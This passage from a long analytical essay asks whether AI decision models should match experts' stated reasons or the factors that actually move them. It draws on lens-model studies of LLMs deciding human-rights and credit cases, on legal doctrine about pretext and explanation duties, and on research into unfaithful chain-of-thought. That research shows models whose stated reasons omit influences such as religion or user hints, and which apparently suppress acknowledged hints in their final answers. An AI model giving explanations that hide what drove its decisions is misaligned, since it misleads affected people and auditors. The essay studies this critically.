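Next they fit one equation to the institution's decisions and another to the model's decisions on the same cases. The decisions are yes or no, so they use *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability, p, of a yes:

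log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are cue values and the b's are their weights, as before. The researchers use a *ridge* version of the regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty makes the estimates steadier when cues tend to occur together, but it also pulls them towards zero.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, if we think of each list as an arrow. With a for the institution's weights and b for the model's, it is:

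cos θ = (a₁b₁ + … + aₖbₖ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₖ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₖ²))

A score of 1 means the model weights the cues in the same proportions as the institution, 0 means no overall resemblance, and −1 means the weights are exactly opposite. Doubling all of a model's weights doesn't change its score. The constant b₀ isn't in the formula, so a model could score 1 and still approve far fewer loans than the bank.

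### Two models and two targets

The formula's result depends heavily on the weights used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court's judges say that, when they decide whether to jail defendants before trial, they give the severity of the offence and the prior record each three times as much weight as the prosecutor's request. Their stated weights are (3, 3, 1), but an equation fitted to their decisions gives (1, 1, 3), so they mostly do what the prosecutor asks.

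Two models have decided the same cases. Model A's fitted weights are (3, 2, 1) and model B's are (1, 1, 2). Against the judges' stated weights, model A scores (9 + 6 + 1) / (√19 × √14), or 0.98. The same calculation gives the other scores:

| | Judges' stated weights (3, 3, 1) | Judges' fitted weights (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (3, 2, 1) | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Model B (1, 1, 2) | 0.75 | 0.98 |

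Model A matches the judges' stated weights more closely than model B does, but model B is closer to how they actually decide. A vendor could truthfully advertise either model as 0.98 aligned with the court. The judges would score only 0.62 against their own stated weights, lower than either model.

Weller and Barkett use fitted weights as the target in both of their studies.

### Fair-trial cases in Strasbourg

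The first study covers 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, using a codebook drawn from the court's case law. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles.

GPT-5.4-mini scored highest (0.844), just ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast (0.842) and GPT-5.4 (0.824). Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored close to zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest (−0.211). The scores did not follow the models' prices or their results on general benchmarks.

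Models with higher scores also agreed with the court's rulings more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Some correlation is expected, because a model that weights the cues as the court does will usually reach the same results. The 30 data points come from ten models under three sets of instructions, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 separate models would.

In one condition, the researchers told the models which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. GPT-5.4-nano's score rose by 0.906, to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.682, to about 0.63. Models that already scored above 0.8 had little room to improve. In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score even more, but Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell by 0.346.

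A developer could therefore fix a badly matched model with little effort in this setting, if someone has already worked out the court's weights. The result shows that these models can follow a written list of weights when the list resembles law they were trained on. It doesn't show whether they would follow an odd or objectionable list.

### What a high score can miss

The court's own equation predicted its rulings only moderately well. Given one case with a violation and one without, it would rank the case with the violation higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a model with a perfect score would match only the part of the court's behaviour that the 45 cues capture.

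The equation also adds up the effect of each cue separately. If the court blames a state for a long delay only when the applicant did not cause it, the equation will give delay a medium weight. A model that counts every long delay slightly against the state, whoever caused it, could get the same weight and a high score, even though it would decide many of these cases differently from the court.

A more serious limit for choosing between stated reasons and actual drivers is that the codebook came from the court's case law, so it contains only factors the court acknowledges. If some judges are harder on certain governments, the codebook has no cue for it. The fitted weights therefore measure only how much the court relied on each factor it admits to using. An auditor who wants to find extralegal influences would have to add them to the codebook first.

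The cues also come from judgments that the court finalised after deciding the case, so a model could score well by responding to the slant of the text.

GPT-5.4-mini, the top-scoring model, also coded the cues, which may have raised its score. If it tended to mark a problem as present in cases it would decide for the applicant, its coding would favour its own way of deciding. The advantage can't be large, because Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same, but having another company's model code the cues too would be an easy check. It would also help to fit the court's weights separately on two halves of its cases and take the cosine between them. If that cosine were only 0.85, a model scoring 0.84 would be about as close to the court as the data could show.

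### The credit study

For their second study, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks and lists 20 facts about each. They had five models classify these people and scored the models on a balanced set of 600.

The models did badly, scoring from −0.246 to 0.057 and agreeing with the labels between 44% and 54% of the time. An equation fitted to the data agreed 71.5% of the time. The models also differed widely in leniency. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet their accuracy was similar. The cosine doesn't measure this difference because it leaves out the constant.

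Three of the 20 facts are legally sensitive: the applicant's age, a combined entry for personal status and sex, and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett measured the share of total weight on individual facts and, among the sensitive ones, focused on the last two. In the benchmark, personal status and sex had a share of 0.16 and foreign-worker status had 0.13, not far from the 0.17 for length of employment. The models' average shares were lower, at 0.08 and 0.11 respectively.

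When the researchers told the models which facts carried the most weight, the models gave more weight to some of them. The average share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share for the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. Of the two sensitive entries, the share for foreign-worker status fell in four models and rose in none, while the average for personal status and sex stayed at about 0.07. No model's overall score rose above 0.21.

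Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted the bank's policy because it encodes discrimination, which would mean safety training was working as intended. They accept that the models may instead be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, or be poor at judging credit.

### Whether the credit labels record decisions

All of these readings assume that the labels are the bank's decisions. The dataset's original page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), classifies people as good or bad credit risks without explaining who judged them. Ulrike Grömping's corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label by whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately includes a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had.

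The labels record what borrowers did, and the study did not compare the models with loan officers. Its benchmark belongs on the environment side of the lens model. The scores show how closely each model's weights resembled the ones that best predicted repayment.

The benchmark's weight on personal status and sex is therefore not evidence that the officers discriminated, or that they didn't, because the data leave out everyone the bank turned away. The weight also doesn't isolate sex, since the dataset uses one code for both single men and non-single women.

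Other coding errors could explain some of the models' poor results. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the popular release reverses the entry for foreign workers. Weller and Barkett cite that release. If their profiles used its descriptions, the people labeled "foreign worker" were not foreign workers. A regression can still work with reversed labels because it uses only the correlation between the codes and repayment. A language model relies on the description, so a wrong description can push its decision the wrong way.

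This possibility also weakens the contrast between the two studies. Weller and Barkett attribute that contrast to the difference between settled legal doctrine and contested social judgments about borrowers. Mislabelled facts and a different kind of target are simpler explanations, and rerunning the study on the corrected data would test the first.

A bank might prefer to train a model to predict repayment rather than match past decisions, since it wants its loans repaid. But it couldn't then say that the model reasons like its loan officers. The law may also forbid a lender to use an applicant's sex, even if sex predicts repayment.

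### What models say about their own weights

The models in the credit study also labelled how important each fact was. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the fitted weights showed that the models generally relied on it less than the benchmark did. Weller and Barkett treat this as a gap between stated and actual reasoning, but for Haiku the size of the gap depends on the instructions. Haiku's fitted share for foreign-worker status was 0.15 at first, slightly more than the benchmark's, and fell to 0.03 only after the model received the benchmark's weights.

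In a cleaner test, Freedman and Toni (2026, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*) gave four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, a series of choices between two invented options. In one set, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each model picked a drug and named the attribute that mattered most. Equations fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute a model named was the most important one according to its equation only 61% of the time.

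Part of the mismatch comes from the measurement. If the equation predicts the wrong option, it will also pick out an attribute that favours that option, which the model is unlikely to name. Close contests also add to the mismatch. When Freedman and Toni looked at the options the models actually chose, the attribute the model named differed from the equation's in 42% of the cases where the top two were nearly tied and in 11% of those with a clear leader. But usually only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would probably match about half the time.

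The researchers then tested 314 cases in which the named attribute and the fitted one differed. Deleting the information about the fitted attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of them, compared with 36% for the named attribute. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it directly tests what affects the choices and doesn't depend on the equation being right. The models' stated reasons had some connection to their choices, but the fitted weights were a better guide.

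Training can improve such reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The models never saw the weights behind those choices. The weights they reported when asked correlated about 0.5 with the weights fitted to their own decisions. Models without the training scored at or barely above chance, so general knowledge of what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

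The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. The correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. For new characters whose preferences the models had to guess, it rose from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.70. That is not far below what Morris and colleagues found among people choosing rental homes, though in both studies the attributes were listed and innocuous.

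Models behave less straightforwardly when a factor is sensitive. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration decisions, models said that gender should not influence the outcome, but their choices between applicants slightly favoured women. The statement is about what ought to matter, so it doesn't strictly contradict the choices. Dhami's magistrates may also have been describing what ought to matter, rather than what influenced them, when they ranked the seriousness of the offence first.

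### Influences missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that changed models' decisions but did not appear in this reasoning as a justification. They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. Their program used one model to list factors that might matter, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the seven models' decisions.

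Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file linked them to a minority religion. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where that sentence changed its decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected the first, citing too much debt for the applicant's income, and approved the second, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. The Chinese judges who awarded more against a landlord of poor character reasoned in much the same way.

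The other effects were similar in size, mostly two to six points. The gender effects favoured women and the race effects favoured minorities. A reviewer reading the explanations one by one could not notice shifts that small.

*From Plausible to Actionable* objects that most tests of this kind don't suit language models, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, so a decision that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. The overall religion effect still holds, since chance changes would cancel out over 2,500 applications. The 12.4% figure is less secure, because some of the changed decisions may have been due to chance, and the model would have been right not to mention religion in those cases.

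Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours one answer. When the hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier test with the same types of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between these rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same responses produced rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

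Where a model acknowledges the hint matters more for anyone who relies on its explanations. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged it in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Some final answers may leave it out just to be brief, since they usually summarise longer notes. Either way, a litigant who received only the answer would usually not learn what had changed it, and some companies don't release the notes.

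### Changing the law that a model cites

A legal explanation normally names the rule behind the result, so changing the rule is a way to test the explanation. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did this with seven open-weight models. In the human rights cases, they kept the facts the same but asked about a different article of the convention. For example, a model might decide whether prison staff violated the right to private life by reading a detainee's medical letters, and then whether the same conduct violated the ban on torture.

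The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less often when the authority changed. In the human rights cases and a set of US Supreme Court cases, 30% to 77% of verdicts changed, compared with 43% to 50% in a test on confidentiality agreements. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in one set of human rights cases, so some of the changes there were probably noise.

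Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is weak evidence that its verdict depends on that authority. That seems right, but the percentages don't show how often models ignored the law. The same facts can violate two articles or neither, in which case the verdict should be the same for both. The researchers therefore treat cases in which the correct answers differ as the cleaner test.

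Their most striking figure, that only 0% to 22% of answers changed in a test on US precedents, is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to choose which of five statements described a precedent's holding. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, so a careful lawyer would work out the holding from the text and give the same answer. The models were also fairly small (8 to 70 billion parameters), and each comparison used about 30 cases.

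### Training models to give reasons that match

Developers who train a model on reasons written after the result was known may teach it to justify results. *JPO* (2026) describes this happening with a model for predicting criminal judgments. A stronger "teacher" model received each case with the real judgment and wrote the reasoning for the smaller model to learn from. In early experiments, the teacher reasoned backwards from the judgment. Judges' opinions used as training material may have the same defect, if Hutcheson was right about how judges write them.

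The researchers constrained the teacher and trained the model further. They then had legal collaborators edit one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases. The final model changed its cited article, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained only on examples and 43% for the original model. These results better support the view that the facts drive the prediction than *JPO*'s view that the written reasoning does, because a model could respond correctly to the drug quantity and still write its reasons afterwards.

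*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to explain their decisions accurately. The researchers insert a factor into a prompt, check whether the model's decision changes, and reward the model for mentioning the factor if and only if it changed the decision. A model could earn that reward by admitting that an applicant's religion affected its decision, or by no longer using religion and not mentioning it. A developer should check which of these happened, because a frank explanation of a discriminatory decision is useful to an auditor but doesn't help the applicant.

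The evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to make a small edit to a text that would reverse their own prediction, and larger models succeeded much more often. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment of hints better than its size did. Both results can be true, because finding an edit that would change a decision takes skill, while mentioning a hint may depend more on what training rewarded.

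### Legal factors inside a model

Since explanations and fitted weights are both indirect, some researchers look at the model's internal calculations. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses an expert-written list of 26 factors in trade secret disputes. One is that the owner took security measures, and another is that a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

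The researchers gave three small open models thousands of short passages and recorded the numbers that each model computed while reading. They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from those numbers whether a factor was present. The probes separated the passages almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models. Much of the information was also available from single features, which a separate tool had extracted from the numbers. Every factor had a feature that scored at least 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

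But a program that only counted words and word pairs also did nearly perfectly, so the probes may have detected typical wording, such as "no access controls", rather than a grasp of the legal idea. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator both that someone *could* have taken the product apart to learn the secret and that the defendant had done so. The law treats these as different facts, and a model that confused them would misjudge some cases.

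Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the model. The judges in the war crimes appeal had read the precedent, but it had no detectable effect on their votes. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models' outputs depend on the features they found. They propose suppressing or strengthening a feature and checking whether the output changes. This would apply the usual test for a driver to features inside the model instead of to the case file.

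## How the law treats a gap between stated and real reasons

The law treats gaps between stated and real reasons differently depending on who makes the decision. In the US, a lender has to tell rejected applicants what actually counted against them, and a rejected worker can try to prove that an employer's stated reason was false. But almost nobody can question a judge about how they reached a ruling.

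### What a lender has to tell a rejected applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or a score that was too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

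A lender can't replace an odd reason with one that sounds more sensible. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons to tick. Under a parallel Federal Reserve rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest item isn't enough if the reasons on the form aren't the ones the lender used. An officer who ticks the closest item because a hunch is hard to put into words would therefore break the rule.

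It can be hard to say which reason was the main one, even for a simple scoring system. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender may look for the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60:

| | Rejected applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
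|---|---|---|---|
| Job history | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Credit record | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 77 |

The first method picks out job history (10 points short) and the second picks out the credit record (14 points short). Matching the average used to select either factor would not, alone, have changed the decision, because the total would have risen only to 55 or 59. The notice describes how the system actually works, but it doesn't necessarily tell the applicant what would have got them the loan.

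When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. This is harder to check, because an officer may review ten facts and be influenced by only two. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

The CFPB (2022) told lenders, in a press release about its first circular on complex algorithms, that they must give specific reasons even when such an algorithm makes the decision. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (CFPB, 2024), dealt with AI and the sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the regulation they interpreted still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for algorithms.

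A change to the discrimination rules may matter more. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has reflected the CFPB's view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains disparate impact as harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau.

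Some states are adding their own rules. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. But a full list of that data could be long and wouldn't by itself tell the customer which items mattered.

### When a neutral reason is a pretext

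Employers don't generally have to send rejected applicants a notice like this, but they may have to defend their reasons in court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an aircraft company had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic who had protested against its hiring practices. The company said it turned him down because he had joined an illegal protest that blocked the roads to its plant with stalled cars.

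The Court set out three steps for such cases. The worker first shows that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them and kept looking. The employer then has to offer a lawful reason for the rejection, as the company had done. Finally, the worker can try to prove that this reason is a *pretext*, or cover, for discrimination. Green could do this, for example, by showing that the company had kept or hired white workers who had done similar things. This comparison resembles an experiment that changes only the worker's race, except that the court has to find a comparable case instead of creating one.

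A worker who proves that an employer's stated reason was false may still lose a discrimination case. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house, lost his job after a series of disciplinary charges. The trial judge found that the charges were not the real reason, because the employer had ignored worse violations by Hicks's colleagues and his boss had provoked the final quarrel. But the judge thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal rather than racial. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker doesn't automatically win when the court disbelieves the employer. Justice Scalia also pointed out in the Court's opinion that companies usually rely on an employee's account of their own state of mind, so a company whose explanation fails in court hasn't necessarily lied.

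An employer can also act on its stated reason and an unlawful one at the same time. The company may have resented Green's blockade and also been less forgiving because he was Black. Since 1991, Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, has let workers win by showing that race was one motivating factor among others. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* reports that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch object to making workers disprove the employer's reason, because that demands more than the statute does. They seem right about cases with mixed motives. The Court has still declined to reconsider the framework, most recently in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

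Similar steps apply in jury selection, where lawyers can reject some prospective jurors without giving a reason. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) barred prosecutors from rejecting jurors because of their race. If the defence raises a plausible suspicion that this has happened, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Even a flimsy reason can count as race-neutral. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted a prosecutor's complaint about a man's long hair and beard as race-neutral, leaving only the question of whether it was sincere.

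Judges therefore look at what the prosecutor did as well as what the prosecutor said. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the prosecutor had asked a total of 145 questions to the five Black prospective jurors he rejected, and 12 to the 11 white jurors who were seated. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Court held that judges can't save a rejection by thinking of a better reason than the one the prosecutor gave.

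This approach works best against prosecutors who know their own motives. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" but not a white juror who behaved the same way. The prosecutor would then sincerely give a reason that race had helped produce. Dislike of the unpleasant general may have had a similar effect on judges, by making the case against him look stronger.

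### Agencies and contrived reasons

Courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision later with a better argument. A court could apply this rule without asking whether the stated reasons actually moved anyone at the agency.

The Supreme Court examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that the evidence available to Ross could support adding the question. But internal records showed that he had wanted it since he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department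 had done so only after they approached it. The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government then dropped the question.

The Court accepted that officials arrive with policy preferences and often have reasons they don't mention, and it said that unstated reasons alone are no ground for rejecting a stated one. It rejected the voting rights explanation because that explanation apparently played no real part in Ross's decision. Philosophers' distinction between discovery and justification would not have changed the result, because the explanation was rejected even though it might have been a good justification if Ross had acted on it. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

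### Why litigants can't question the judge

The law gives judges much more protection, although the leading case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), was about an official. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents in Kansas City, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court ruled that he should never have been questioned this way, because a judge could not be and the Secretary deserved similar respect. Courts can make an exception for officials when there is strong evidence of bad faith, and this exception led to the disclosure of the census records.

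Judges' stated reasons also matter less than agencies' to whether their decisions are upheld. An appeals court can usually uphold a ruling on any ground that the record supports, even if the trial judge relied on a bad one. This rule helped Hutcheson's colleagues who reached sound judgments but wrote poor opinions. An agency that relied on a bad ground would normally have to decide again.

The law tries to keep improper influences away from judges in advance, rather than establish afterward what moved them. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a coal executive had spent $3 million to help elect a West Virginia judge who would soon hear his company's appeal. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great, without deciding whether he was actually biased.

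None of this would help a defendant whom the judges disliked. In the war crimes appeal, only a comparison between groups of judges revealed the effect of dislike, and US courts have been reluctant to accept group comparisons as proof about one case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man condemned to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, after adjustment for other factors. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

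### Whether judges owe the public their real reasons

If nobody can question judges about their reasons, the public has to rely on their honesty. "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), by the law professor David Shapiro, argues that judges have a strong duty not to misstate their reasons, because statutes and precedents can't restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about the law and write another. Shapiro allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as when a judge can prevent a grave injustice only by lying.

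Schwartzman bases the duty on legitimacy. He argues that because judges use the state's power to force people to act, they owe those people a justification that the judges themselves believe is adequate. An argument that the judge privately rejects doesn't meet that standard, even if it would persuade everyone else. The standard is stricter than legal soundness, but it doesn't require judges to list everything that influenced them.

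In "When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons" (2015), Mathilde Cohen doubts that more explanation is always better. Writing reasons takes time, and long opinions can leave people less sure what the rule is. Requiring reasons can also make judges less sincere. For example, if three judges reject an appeal for different reasons but must write a single opinion, they may settle on an argument that none of them finds convincing. A one-line dismissal would give the public less information but would not misstate the judges' reasons.

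Cohen's argument for letting judges stay silent about their reasons is convincing, but it gives little support to false explanations. It also matters for training data, because a model trained on a compromise opinion would learn an argument that moved none of the judges who signed it, while a one-line dismissal would at least not mislead it. But a duty of sincerity can't make judges disclose influences they don't notice.

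### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. It applies when an organization relies on the output of a listed "high-risk" system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, and helping judges interpret or apply the law. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This requirement is looser than the US credit rule's because it doesn't expressly require the organization to disclose the factors actually scored.

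The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponed provisions include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

Older data protection law already goes further in some cases. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court rejected a bare formula as too opaque and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to requiring disclosure of the factors that actually determined the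 result. But the right covers only automated decisions, so it may not help when a person makes the final choice.

### Decisions copied from someone else

These rules mostly require both that the stated reasons be true and that the factors behind the decision be lawful. A lender that refuses a woman credit because of her sex breaks the law even if it truthfully tells her so. If it refuses her for missed payments but blames her job history, it has used a lawful factor but broken the notice rule. *Hicks* is a partial exception, because an employer can win despite a false explanation if nobody proves that the real reason was discriminatory. Judges are supposed to meet both requirements, but whether they do is rarely checked directly.

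The rules fit less well when a model copies decisions that people made. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to reject immigrants out of prejudice, and the bank trains a model on their decisions using data that doesn't show who was an immigrant. The model might learn to reject people who recently moved to their address. Its notices would give "length of residence" as the reason, and the bank would not have to explain why that counts. The prejudice would still affect applicants, even though every stated reason was true.

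Pretext doctrine would be hard to apply to this case because it requires showing that a person had a discriminatory purpose. The officers didn't make the new decisions, and the developer may not have known about the officers' prejudice. A disparate impact claim could address the harm without proof of anyone's purpose, but the CFPB now says the credit act doesn't allow such claims.

The protection for judges' thinking doesn't carry over easily to models either. Questioning judges about every ruling could threaten their independence and prolong lawsuits indefinitely, but rerunning a model with a different defendant does neither. A court might want to keep a model's workings private for other reasons, such as protecting a vendor's trade secrets. *Morgan* would still presumably protect a judge from having to explain how much the model's advice had influenced them.

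The census case does suggest a risk in using models only to write the reasons. If an agency picks a result for one reason and has a model draft a better reason, the explanation is as contrived as the one the Supreme Court rejected, even if it is well argued. Using a model only to forecast rulings doesn't raise this problem, because a forecast is not a decision that someone has to justify.

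## The arguments for each answer and for a third

The law can require a bank to give its real reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the bank's model should match the reasons loan officers give or the factors that move them. There are serious arguments for both, and also arguments for a third target, the reasons experts would still accept after learning what moves them.

### For and against stated reasons

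The main argument for stated reasons is about the people whom a decision affects:

1. People should be able to see the grounds for a decision, dispute them and appeal.
2. They can dispute only grounds that somebody has stated.
3. The grounds that experts state in public are usually ones that their profession accepts as proper.
4. So a model that decides cases should decide them on the grounds that experts state.

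Stated reasons give the losing party something to contest. If a court dismisses an appeal because it arrived on day 16, the party can produce a receipt from day 15, whereas a party who lost because the judge disliked her manner has no such evidence to offer and probably doesn't know she needs any. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein write in *Generative Misinterpretation* that society mostly treats judges' opinions as legitimate because they represent principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that published reasons also help later judges by showing them how to use the case as a precedent.

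Stated reasons also do well on a test that *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses to evaluate written principles for AI models. The test comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires principles to be acceptable to everyone they govern. Someone who loses a case could accept a rule about deadlines, but could hardly accept a rule that judges may punish people they dislike.

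The best reply is that stated reasons often don't determine a result. When precedents support several rules equally well, Caputo writes, a judge chooses among them by considerations such as justice or policy. If the opinion doesn't explain that choice, a model trained on it learns which rule the judge chose but not how to choose next time. A model given the war crimes appeal would still have to decide whether to follow the earlier ruling. If it does whatever is more common in its training data, that frequency becomes an unstated factor driving its decisions.

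Stated reasons can also leave out an expert's skill, as they did for Hutcheson's colleagues, who reached sound judgments but wrote poor opinions. And they can disguise a decision made on other grounds. Grimmelman and colleagues warn that language models make this easier, because they can produce persuasive legal text without doing the legal reasoning it is supposed to represent.

The worry that stated reasons are cover for the real ones is less serious for a model than for a judge, because a developer can rerun the case to test the model's stated reasons. So it is a good reason to test models, but not to give up on stated reasons. Testing doesn't answer the other two replies, because a model can't follow reasons that nobody wrote down.

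### For and against actual drivers

People who prefer actual drivers can appeal to expertise:

1. Experts often decide better than they can explain.
2. The skill they can't explain affects their decisions but is missing from their reasons.
3. So a model has to learn from what moves their decisions if it is to be as good as they are.

Someone who believes in Llewellyn's situation sense would probably make this argument. A second argument is that a lawyer who wants to predict what a court will do needs to know what influences its decisions. A third is about honesty. A model trained on judicial opinions learns a partly fictional account of judging, so a court that replaced its judges with that model would change how it decides cases while appearing to carry on as before.

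The trouble with the argument from expertise is that experts' decisions reflect biases and passing influences, such as fatigue, as well as skill. *The Inversion Problem* describes developers who train an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping it will predict another. An algorithm that replaces a radiologist, for example, predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but its developers hope for the one the radiologist would reach on reflection.

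Even perfect knowledge of what moves experts would not show what should move them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. A developer who copies only good experts still has to decide which experts are good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that people's choices are not a sufficient guide for AI, since they may be misinformed or harmful.

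The argument from expertise holds in a weaker form. If many experienced judges respond to a factor that none of them mentions, that factor may track something important, and a developer should investigate it before removing it. This is a reason to study the factors that actually move experts, but it doesn't justify copying all of them.

The argument from honesty doesn't require copying them either. The court could simply tell the public that the model decides differently from its judges.

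### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

A developer might hope to sort the good drivers from the bad ones by collecting more data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that data alone can't do it. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person with a short equation:

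π = p(R)

R is the person's *reward function*, which scores how much they value each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The result, π, is what the person does in every possible situation. An observer can see π and wants to know R.

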